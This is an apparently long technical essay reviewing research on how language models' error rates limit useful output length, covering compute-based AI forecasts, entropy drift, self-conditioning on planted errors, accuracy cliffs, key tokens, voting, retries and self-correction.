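These dates include a correction that Epoch AI made in July 2023 because the method gives an upper bound rather than a best guess. The correction shrinks the distance from 10²⁵ by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the dates as its authors' considered opinion. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a single-author essay, gives a more cautious 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043.

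#### Objections to the direct approach

Barnett expected criticism and wrote that the method would most likely be useless for forecasting transformative AI. He doubted that the loss indicates much about what a model can do, and that anyone can extend a scaling law over so many orders of magnitude.

Readers of his post added that the Chinchilla law describes internet text, but the forecast concerned scientific papers, which may follow a different law. One reader objected that an important paper goes beyond all earlier papers, so a model could imitate the existing literature perfectly without being able to discover anything. Barnett replied that he basically agreed with these criticisms but did not find them devastating, because he was trying to improve on the forecast based on the brain.

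The same reader argued that *E* is the loss that one type of model would reach with unlimited size and data, and need not equal the true unpredictability of language. Barnett answered that the two should be equal for a sufficiently flexible model, but he accepted that real models might fall short, for example because of a limited context window. If *E* is higher than the true unpredictability, the reducible loss is larger than the formula implies, and the model is easier to tell from a person.

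Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the idea and recommended publication, but questioned several assumptions. The scaling law has enough adjustable constants that it might fit past data without predicting new data. The derivation also assumes that a long enough sample of language will reveal its statistics, which may not be true of texts that contain new discoveries. Human judges who knew they were slow to update could correct for it. Sempere thought people were more likely to misread some of the evidence than to undervalue all of it by the same factor.

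Sempere's objection about rare giveaways matters most for useful output length. A model's output might be indistinguishable from a person's except for an occasional obvious sign, like the badly drawn hands in some AI images. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that one token in 1,000 is a blunder no person would make. Its reducible loss is only about 0.001. With a slowdown of 50, the formula gives a *k*-performance of about 88,000 tokens, but a judge who recognises the blunder will need only about 1,000. By a strict standard, the model's useful output length at a 50% threshold is only about 690 tokens.

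*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* later examined how much the dates depended on the inputs by replacing Epoch AI's defaults with predictions from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. Most of the difference in the resulting dates came from the participants' very different expectations for spending growth and algorithmic progress. Their overall forecasts for transformative AI were much later than even those dates.

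Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, published in May 2024, tried other plausible values for the slowdown factor and the required length, some of which moved the median date a few decades later. It also put the corrected Chinchilla law into an alternative version of the model, which moved the dates earlier, as expected if halving the loss takes 49 times the compute instead of 90. The results varied so widely that the method was better suited to showing which quantities to measure than to predicting a year. Epoch AI switched off the interactive version in March 2024, when it updated its website.

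### What the loss leaves out

Both derivations assume that when average loss falls, the errors that matter fall too. But the average covers every token, and most tokens in a text are easy or have little effect on its quality. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that this averaging hides useful information about how a model will perform. They also point out that as models get larger, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, so no single family of curves fits all tasks.

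Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, only ten of which are decisive, and the reducible loss is 0.02 at every token. If we treat the loss at the decisive tokens as an error rate, the model gets all ten right about 82% of the time. If more training halves the loss on the other 990 tokens, the average loss falls by almost half, but the chance of success stays at 82%. If training instead cuts the loss on the ten decisive tokens to a tenth, the average falls by less than 1%, but the chance of success rises to 98%. Outputs can then be ten times as long with the original 82% chance of success.

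Gadre and colleagues found that the average error on 17 tasks fell in a regular way as the loss fell. They predicted this average to within one percentage point for a model that took 20 times as much compute as their experiments, but the error on individual tasks was much harder to predict.

A study by Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases across 46 tasks. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* questions this percentage, because reasonable observers may disagree about which graphs show a regular trend. Even so, anyone forecasting how long a legal contract a model can usefully write should measure the model's errors in contracts rather than assume that they fall along with its loss on internet text.

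Another difficulty is that a low loss means close imitation of people, and people make mistakes. Suppose that 60% of human texts answer some question correctly and 40% repeat a common error. A model that reproduces these proportions exactly has no reducible loss at that token, yet it is wrong 40% of the time. If a developer then trains the model until its error rate is 1%, its reducible loss at that token rises from zero to about 1.2, because it now gives the common error far less probability than the error has in human text.

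Reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable without lowering its pretraining loss, and the Chinchilla law does not cover it. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for such advances only by treating their method's result as an upper bound. Epoch AI explained that it is an upper bound because developers might find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training large models to imitate people.

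If nothing else changed, more pretraining could therefore double useful output length every 1.4 to 3 years. METR originally measured a much shorter doubling time for task length, about seven months. Task length and output length are different quantities, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by pretraining alone.

### Reliability ceilings

Reinforcement learning cannot help when the request doesn't determine what the customer wants. Majumdar's reliability ceiling addresses this case. It equals the share of the uncertainty about the desired output *Y* that the request *X* removes, or *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the request and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount the request removes.

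Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into two kinds. The first could be removed by more information, such as a stated preference for short paragraphs. The second depends on taste and has no settled answer. A formal proof has neither kind, and a medical diagnosis has only the first, because further tests could in principle settle it. A poem has some of the second, so its ceiling stays below 100% however detailed the request is.

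The proof that no model can exceed the ceiling uses a standard theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. The ceiling is the share of the information needed to identify the output that the request provides, which can differ from the success rate. Suppose customers make eight kinds of request, each of which fits eight different outputs, and all 64 outputs are equally likely. Singling out one of the 64 takes six yes-or-no questions, and knowing the request settles three of them, so the ceiling is 50%. The best possible model succeeds one time in eight if each customer insists on one particular output, but it can succeed every time if customers accept any of the eight that fit their request.

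Majumdar recognises this problem in code, where programs with different variable names can do the same job, and proposes treating all programs that pass the same tests as one output. The ceiling then depends on what counts as acceptable, as useful output length does.

On most writing benchmarks, the five best models score close together and well below full marks. On the mathematics benchmarks where the best models score close together, the top scores are nearly perfect. A lower ceiling for writing would explain this difference, but models with similar training might also have similar scores until a better model exceeds them.

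Majumdar also derives that an output of *n* tokens, written one at a time, fails with probability at least 1 − exp(−*en*) if the error rate per token is at most *e*. This cannot be right as printed, because a model that makes no errors meets the condition and never fails. The condition should be an error rate of at least *e*. The result is then close to LeCun's formula and also assumes that the model does not recover from errors.

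The paper then derives the Chinchilla law from the structure of the tasks in the training data. Two of its assumptions are already power laws, so the power-law result is not very surprising. It also assumes that a language model's errors shrink with more data as they do in kernel regression, a simpler statistical method that uses a fixed description of the data. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that such theories offer limited guidance, because language models learn their own description of the data as they train.

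The derived formula also uses the larger of the size and data terms, while the Chinchilla law adds them. The sum is at most twice the larger term, reaching that when the two are equal, so the derivation recovers the rate at which the loss falls but not the exact law.

None of these problems affects the basic point about ambiguous requests. A forecaster can apply it without the theory by estimating how often even a flawless writer would misjudge what the customer wanted.

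## When one error leads to more

The doubling rule treats errors as independent, but one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a model writing a woman's biography says she was born in 1912 instead of 1921. It will then give her age as 27 rather than 18 when war breaks out in 1939, and it may invent a career to fill the extra years.

A wrong fact can carry forward into later text. A mistake may also raise the model's overall error rate, causing new errors unrelated to the first. Both effects matter only to readers who tolerate a few errors, because for a reader who tolerates none, all that matters is whether a first mistake becomes more likely as the output grows.

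### Exposure bias

In pretraining, a wrong prediction does not affect the next one, because the model always continues from text that a person wrote. Once the model is in use, it has to continue from its own words, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model to people's text and never to its own. One example is Razied's chess commentary, in which the model captured a queen that was still on the board.

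In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias, as Sinha and colleagues recount. The model trains on its own output, including its mistakes, so it can learn to correct them instead of adding more. Since developers now use reinforcement learning widely, exposure bias should be weaker in current models than in models trained only to imitate text.

### Drift in ordinary text

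In ordinary text, exposure bias shows up as growing randomness, which researchers measure with entropy. A model's entropy at a given position is the average of −ln(*p*) over the tokens it might write there, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 4.6 when a hundred are. The loss also averages −ln(*p*), but over the tokens that people wrote.

If a model's own text were just like human text, its entropy when generating would equal its loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured how far real models depart from this equality. Text tends to become incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

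Models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Most tests used base models, which have only been pretrained. On human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end. On the models' own text, entropy kept rising, and the gap between entropy and loss widened as the text grew longer.

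In 2020, Braverman and colleagues proved a limit on how fast this can happen. If a model's KL divergence from human text is ε, its entropy at step *t* can differ from its loss by at most about ε + √(ε*t*). In long outputs the second term dominates, and it depends only on the product of ε and *t*. Halving the divergence therefore doubles the length at which a given gap between entropy and loss becomes possible. This matches the doubling rule, but only for the worst case.

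On prose, the models that Cao and colleagues measured improved slowly with size. Large Llama 2 and Pythia models drifted about as fast as small ones. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap between entropy and loss was proportional to model size to the power of about −0.13, so halving the gap takes a model roughly 200 times as large. If the training data grow in proportion, that means about 40,000 times the compute, compared with about 90 times for halving the reducible loss. The gap shrank much faster on code, where the exponent was about −0.35, so halving it takes a model about seven times as large, with about 50 times the compute.

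Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to rare words and ideas. If a model writes something it saw only once in training, it has little basis for continuing, and the text that follows may go wrong. With more data, the model learns more about these rare words and ideas but also encounters new ones.

If the frequency of the *i*-th most common item is proportional to 1/*i*^α, the chance of writing something seen only once shrinks like *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces this chance. For the code collection, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to the measured value. Three collections of text are too few to establish this relationship, but it is a reason to expect useful lengths to grow faster for programs than for prose.

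Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent answers, partly because the program that chooses the tokens can exclude unlikely ones or reduce their probability. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, also lowers entropy, and in the largest models it lowered it too far. Both methods raise the loss on human text, so the model covers less of the variety in what people write. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could in principle avoid this trade-off, but their procedure is impractical.

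The rise in entropy shows that a model's text moves away from human text within a thousand tokens, but it doesn't measure how many of the resulting sentences are wrong. Entropy can be high when a model gives similar probabilities to two good sentences, and close to zero when it writes a false one.

### A running sum with planted errors

To find out whether earlier mistakes cause later ones, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required almost no knowledge and no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right answers are 88, 57 and −7. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

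All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the smallest in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of numbers, they were almost perfect over many turns. They struggled when they also had to keep a running total.

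Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline consists of new mistakes. For example, if the model had written 67 instead of 57 and the next number was −64, then 3 counted as correct.

This decline might have been due only to the conversation getting longer. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, and they call this additional loss self-conditioning.

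Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer, but they were no better at handling errors planted in earlier turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in those turns rose.

Self-conditioning may come from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its instructions. A model that is good at continuing patterns will follow a page of wrong sums with more wrong sums, just as it would with correct ones. More pretraining makes models better at continuing patterns, so it may not remove the problem.

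Similar failures occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs, already annotated by other researchers, from three tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These shares are rough because they include agents that got stuck in a loop or misjudged their own progress, and because nobody planted errors to test what caused the failures.

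### What thinking changes

Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was not enough for the Gemma 3 models, which still made more mistakes after planted errors. Telling models to check earlier answers did not fully solve the problem either, but removing old turns from the context reduced it.

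Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to get the right answer rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so less of the model's past text remains in its context at each new turn. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the thinking, which suggests that the models computed each total afresh.

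A model that makes an error in a running sum can start again, because the dictionary and the list of words remain in the context. In a novel, the events of chapter ten depend on what the model wrote in chapters one to nine, and if chapter three contains a contradiction, the model has no separate list of correct events to start again from. The result for sums therefore does not show that thinking would stop errors from spreading in long prose.

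Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single response. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With thinking, the longest lists were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate per step were constant, these results would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

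All four models date from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the numbers describe that year. The lengths are measured in steps, not tokens. The model does the work in its thinking, and its visible answer is a single number. Sinha and colleagues limited thinking models to 32,000 tokens per turn. If that limit also applied to GPT-5, it used at most about 15 tokens per step, and its 80% length for this task was at most 32,000 tokens, including thinking.

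Addition may also make the models look more capable than they are. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle add many at once instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), which are harder to compute in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again made a large difference.

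### Later tests of self-conditioning

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse when it could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking, so a limited amount of thinking is not always enough to prevent the drop.

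Planting more errors lowered accuracy further. Among three small open models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five. Much of the drop came from models copying the planted answer. After ten planted errors, that answer made up 75% to 99% of the wrong answers that seven small models gave on one science test. Nam and colleagues repeated the same question, so their experiment shows that models repeat earlier mistakes, while Sinha and colleagues showed that models also make new ones.

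Errors can also become more frequent when the model has no earlier errors to copy. In the ledger task, Serval looked separately at runs in which the small model Qwen3-8B had made no mistake of any kind so far. Its error rate for recognising repeated records still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps in the first half to 5 in 385 in the second. Eight errors are weak evidence, but repeating the test on a second computer gave nearly the same result.

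In the same experiment, when Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's previously flawless count went wrong in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers, 63% of all lines had a wrong number. The model seldom recovered once the count was off. The irrelevant text hardly affected its ability to add two figures from the current record, a task that does not depend on earlier answers.

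Current models also do worse as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that simulate three-dimensional worlds. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, but the drop was much smaller when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), five models that had failed at part of a task corrected it within seven further attempts 87.9% of the time on small workloads, but 73.0% on workloads about sixteen times as large. Errors were not deliberately inserted in either test, so the declines could come from length, difficulty or earlier mistakes.

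### The accuracy cliff

The most relevant evidence for a reader who tolerates no errors is the collapse in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found on three mechanical tasks. Two were letter replacement and addition. The third, from quantum physics, was multiplying Pauli strings, which are strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z. The model multiplies two strings position by position according to a fixed table and keeps track of one overall factor that can change at every position.

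Hou and colleagues usually posed 100 problems at each length, ten to a prompt, and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. The table gives the lengths at which accuracy fell to 50%. Letter replacement used an alphabet of 13 letters. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Model | Letter replacement | Addition (digits) | Pauli strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | – | – |
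| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

The ranking of the models depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 could add numbers more than three times as long as Grok 4 could, but could replace less than a third as many letters. These lengths are much shorter than the 2,176 steps GPT-5 managed in the running sum. Part of the difference is that each prompt contained ten problems, so strings of 167 letters add up to 1,670 letters in one reply. A single wrong letter also makes an answer wrong, whereas only the final total counted in the running sum.

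In all 19 combinations of model and task that Hou and colleagues measured, accuracy fell more steeply with length than a constant error rate predicts. Under a constant error rate, the distance between the lengths at which accuracy is 80% and 20% is twice the length at which it is 50%. The measured distance was between 0.6 and 1.6 times the 50% length.

Self-conditioning alone is an unlikely explanation, because only the first mistake in an answer affects this score. Earlier errors could still contribute if the models make uncorrected mistakes in their thinking before the answer begins, or if a wrong answer to one of the ten problems affects the next.

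Lack of room in the context window cannot explain the cliff either, since these tasks need only a tiny part of the window. Hou and colleagues leave the actual cause open, but they offer a model from the physics of magnets in which each position in the answer can influence whether any other is correct. This model produces a cliff only because they assume that these influences do not weaken as the answer gets longer.

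### What the cliff does to a forecast

The curve that Hou and colleagues use gives the chance of a perfect answer of *N* steps as

exp(−*b* × *N* × *a*^(*N* − 1))

Here *b* is the error rate in a one-step task, and *a* is the factor by which the error rate per step grows with each added step. If *a* is 1, the curve follows the ordinary rule, and halving *b* doubles the length. If *a* is greater than 1, halving *b* less than doubles the length, because longer tasks have a higher error rate per step.

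If *b* is 0.01 and *a* is 1.02, the 50% length is about 35 steps. Halving *b* raises it to about 51, a gain of 16 steps instead of the 35 that the doubling rule predicts. Further halvings add slightly more each time, but never more than ln(2)/ln(*a*), which is 35 steps in this example. Each halving therefore adds a roughly fixed number of steps rather than doubling the length.

Hou and colleagues also give a shortcut formula for the length at which accuracy collapses, 1 + ln(1/*b*)/ln(*a*). In the same example, this length rises from 234 to 269 steps when *b* halves. But the error rate per step reaches 1 at this length, and by then the chance of a perfect answer is practically zero, so a forecast of useful length should start from 35 steps rather than 234.

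Some of the other curves that fit the measurements imply more long-run growth in useful length. A stretched exponential, exp(−(*N*/*N*₀)^γ), where *N*₀ sets the length scale and γ the steepness of the fall, had the best fit in 14 of the 19 combinations. Under this curve, if better training halves the chance of failure at short lengths, the useful length grows by a factor of 2^(1/γ). This factor is less than 2 when γ is greater than 1, but it is the same for each halving.

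The table compares the 50% lengths, in steps, that the three curves give when all start at 35 steps. The last column uses γ = 2.

| Halvings of the error rate | Doubling rule | Curve with *a* = 1.02 | Stretched exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 140 | 200 |
| 10 | 36,000 | 280 | 1,100 |

The two steeper curves give similar results for a single halving of the error rate. Over the range of steepness that Hou and colleagues measured, either curve predicts that the useful length grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7. If the error rate halves every 1.7 years, as in one estimate for pretraining, the length at first doubles every two to six years. After ten halvings, the two curves differ by a factor of four, and both predict far shorter lengths than the doubling rule does. Data from a single year are not enough to choose between the two curves.

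When errors compound, a strict reliability threshold shortens the usable length by a smaller factor than it would at a constant error rate. With *b* at 0.0001 and *a* at 1.02, the 50% length is 184 steps and the 99% length is 43, a ratio of about four instead of 69. The 80% length is about three quarters of the 50% length instead of about a third.

All these forecasts hold *a* fixed while *b* falls, which may be wrong. If better training halves ln(*a*) along with *b*, the length doubles, from 35 steps to 70 in the example. The fitted values of *a* varied across models and tasks, from 1.003 to 1.10. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's additions, which stayed reliable the longest, the steepness of the measured curves implies that *a* was at most about 1.006. But these measurements cover one generation of models, so they don't show how quickly *a* improves.

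A forecaster can avoid assuming a particular curve for how success falls with length by giving the same task to successive generations of models and recording the 50% length for each. This is the output length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the error rate on short tasks halves from one generation to the next and the 50% length doubles, length is growing in inverse proportion to the error rate for that task, whatever the shape of the curve.

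## When errors matter little or are corrected

Useful outputs may be much longer than the error rate suggests, because some errors matter little and others can be corrected. Readers forgive a clumsy adjective, and a model whose program crashes can fix the fault and run it again. The doubling rule leaves out both cases, since it assumes that every error ruins the output and is never corrected. How much longer outputs can be depends on how many tokens matter and how many of the errors in them are caught.

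### Key tokens and the two-rate model

*Beyond Exponential Decay* divides tokens into two groups with different error rates. Key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge. They include factual claims, words such as "not", and pronouns that refer to somebody mentioned pages earlier. The remaining tokens follow from grammar, common phrases and the last few sentences. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, with error rate *e*, and the others have a much lower error rate *f*, the chance that the whole output is right is about

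(1 − *e*)ᵏ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose 9% of tokens are key, *e* is 1 in 1,000 and *f* is 1 in 100,000. A text of 10,000 tokens then has 0.9 expected errors in its 900 key tokens and 0.09 in the other 9,100. The 50% length is about 7,000 tokens. If training removed every error in the key tokens, the 50% length would rise to about 76,000 tokens and stay there until *f* fell too. The two-rate model's assumption that *f* approaches zero as context accumulates is optimistic, given that Cao and colleagues found models' own text growing more random as it got longer.

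The 9% figure comes from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* They compared the probability a model gives each token when it has all the preceding text with the probability it gives when it has only a short stretch just before the token. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a log probability more than 2 higher with the full text, which means the full text made them over seven times as likely. This supports the figure for one kind of document, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* applies it to natural text in general.

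Fang and colleagues also compared the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of a range of models with their scores on LongBench, a set of tests about long documents. The correlation was only −0.18 when perplexity was calculated over all tokens, but −0.96 when it was calculated over key tokens alone. Models with lower perplexity on key tokens therefore nearly always scored higher.

But LongBench mostly tests how well a model reads a long text, while a forecast of output length depends on how well it writes one. Also, some tokens depend on distant context without being decisive, and some decisive tokens depend only on nearby text. In a budget, for example, a wrong digit in a sum makes the total wrong even if both numbers are on the line above. Fang and colleagues also exclude tokens to which the model gives a probability below about 14% even with the full text, because distant context doesn't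 make them predictable. A model may well be most likely to make errors on those tokens.

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked only at tokens that three small open models predicted correctly and confidently, and measured the shortest stretch of preceding text that was enough for each prediction. In long documents such as government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, the last 96 tokens were enough 75% to 80% of the time. The other 20% to 25% of tokens needed more, which is at least twice the share that Fang and colleagues found with a different way of counting.

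Perplexity on key tokens also does worse on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways to write out reasoning, reports correlations of about 0.6 for this measure and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning was probably too short for distant context to matter.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* describes itself as a synthesis of other people's results rather than a derivation. Nobody has yet measured *k*, *e* and *f* together on one benchmark, so its predictions about long outputs are based on argument, not fitted to data.

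*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how the loss on key tokens falls. It covers 109 combinations of model size and training data, with models of 31 to 821 million parameters. The loss fell as a sum of power laws in model size, the amount of ordinary training text and the amount of long training text. A law fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's loss to within 2% on average.

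The loss on key tokens seems to fall about as predictably as the overall loss, at least in small models. The fitted law contains a negative constant, so with enough training it would predict a loss below zero, which is impossible. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat it only as a description of the range they tested.

### How the number of key tokens grows

If we ignore errors on non-key tokens in the two-rate model, a reliability threshold *s* allows about −ln(*s*)/*e* key tokens. Halving *e* therefore doubles the number of key tokens a model can get through, but the effect on output length depends on how *k* grows with *n*.

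If *k* is proportional to *n*, the length doubles, as under Razied's rule. If *k* grows as the square root of *n*, a text with twice as many key tokens is four times as long. If *k* grows as the logarithm of *n*, the new length is the square of the old one. Each case in the table starts at 1,000 tokens.

| Halvings of the key-token error rate | *k* proportional to length | *k* grows as the square root | *k* grows as the logarithm |
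|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 1 trillion |
| 3 | 8,000 | 64,000 | 10²⁴ |

The number of key tokens might also stop growing as the text gets longer. Suppose a kind of text never has more than 100 key tokens. If the error rate per key token is below 0.22%, the model gets all 100 right at least 80% of the time, so output of any length meets an 80% success threshold. At higher error rates, the threshold still limits length.

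These cases differ so much that a forecast is of little use until we know which one applies. *Beyond Exponential Decay* favours slow growth in the number of key tokens, *k*, because even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical decisions. Its evidence doesn't establish this. If 9% of tokens are key in texts of every length, *k* is proportional to the text's length, *n*, and the ordinary doubling rule holds. The paper's prediction that the share of key tokens is stable contradicts its prediction that their number grows more slowly than the text.

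The paper's main evidence for a fixed number is a system that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result shows how little of a text a model may need to answer questions about it, but it doesn't measure how many decisions are involved in writing the text.

Without measurements, we can only infer from the kind of text how the number of key tokens grows with length. A long list of sums is the easiest case. The digits in each sum don't follow from the sums before it, so doubling the number of sums doubles the number of key tokens.

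A mathematical proof is probably similar. Its strategy may depend on only a handful of decisions, however long the proof is. But every line has to follow from earlier lines, and one invalid step breaks the argument, so a longer proof can fail in more places.

A novel is harder to classify. Its author settles the premise, setting and main characters early, and much of the later text draws on those choices, which suggests that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length. But each chapter also adds facts that later chapters must not contradict. If any new fact can contradict any earlier one, the number of possible contradictions grows as the square of the length, and halving the chance of each would allow a novel only about 1.4 times as long. The case for a fixed number of key tokens is strongest for repetitive text, such as a thousand letters from one template, but even there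 each letter adds key tokens for its own name and address.

### Slips and hard steps

A commenter on the Interconnects article on scaling pointed out that an error rate of 1% per step can have different causes. The model may be capable of every step but make a random slip in one out of a hundred. Or 99 steps may be easy for it and one too hard. The hard steps may have little in common, or they may all require the same ability, which the model lacks.

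The distinction affects how quickly errors will fall. The reader expected more training to reduce random slips, and larger models to handle a wide variety of hard steps. A single missing ability is less predictable, because some extra training on the right examples might supply it, or the gap might be a deep problem that scale alone doesn't solve. The reader saw OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to think before answering, as an example of new training supplying a missing ability. The article's author replied that the average error rate combines all these causes.

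Running the same steps again is a better way to tell slips from errors on hard steps, because slips will turn up in different places each time, while hard steps will go wrong repeatedly.

Majority voting can correct occasional slips, but not errors on steps that are always too hard for the model. Suppose a model answers each step three times independently and the program takes the majority answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of a slip, two or more are wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the 50% length (the number of steps the model has a 50% chance of completing without error) rises from 69 to about 2,300. If instead one step in a hundred is always too hard for the model, all three answers to that step are wrong and the 50% length stays at 69.

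Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model gets a step right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. If it gets a step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the majority is right 35% of the time. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found in practice that more votes improved results on easy questions and worsened them on difficult ones. On a mixture of questions, accuracy could rise and then fall as the number of votes increased.

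Retries are more powerful than votes, but they need a checker that can recognise a right answer. With a perfect checker, three independent attempts at a 1% error rate fail only if all three are wrong, which happens one time in a million. The formula for voting in *Beyond Exponential Decay* actually describes retries with a perfect checker and independent errors, so it overstates what a majority vote can do. Retries also help with hard steps that the model sometimes gets right. If it gets a step right one time in ten, a vote will nearly always fail, but 22 attempts and a perfect checker give a 90% chance of success.

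*Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a result in which taking the most common of several answers improved a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. This works because mistakes in reasoning tend to vary between attempts, so many of them cancel out. It helps less when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then tends to fail in the same way. The paper gives no way to tell in advance which kind of error a task will produce.

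### Errors that the model repairs

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* reproduces an exchange of comments between Razied and the writer Gwern, who called LeCun "trivially wrong" and objected that models can correct a wrong answer.

Gwern's objection refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show how often models correct their mistakes. Gwern also wondered whether a model would play better chess if it wrote out the full position at each move and checked its move against that position. Another participant tried something similar with one of OpenAI's weaker chatbots. Even when the chatbot reprinted the position before every move, it made basic blunders, such as moving the king from a square it wasn't on.

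If the model or a checker corrects a share *r* of the errors, the useful output length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). An *r* of 0.9 gives the tenfold gain described earlier, so a 50% length of 7,000 tokens becomes 70,000. Pretraining alone would take about five to ten years to produce the same gain, at the doubling times of 1.4 to 3 years estimated earlier. The same increase in *r* has a larger effect when *r* is already high. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the length, and raising it to 0.99 makes the length a hundred times the original.

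This calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the model makes an error in 1% of steps and catches 90% of them, but also replaces a correct answer with a wrong one in 0.5% of the steps it got right. The final error rate is then about 0.6%, and the length grows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 10. Hard steps also limit the gain: if half of all errors come from steps that are as hard for the checker as for the model, *r* cannot exceed 0.5 and the length can at most double.

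AI agents repair some of their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 88 failed runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. In 11 of them, the fault that caused the failure came after the marked step. In most of those 11, the agents had made a real error at the marked step and repaired it, but failed because of a different error that they never corrected. In another 37 runs, the fault began before the marked step, by a median of three steps, so errors can also go unnoticed for a while. These figures don't show how often agents recover, because the sample excludes runs in which they repaired every error.

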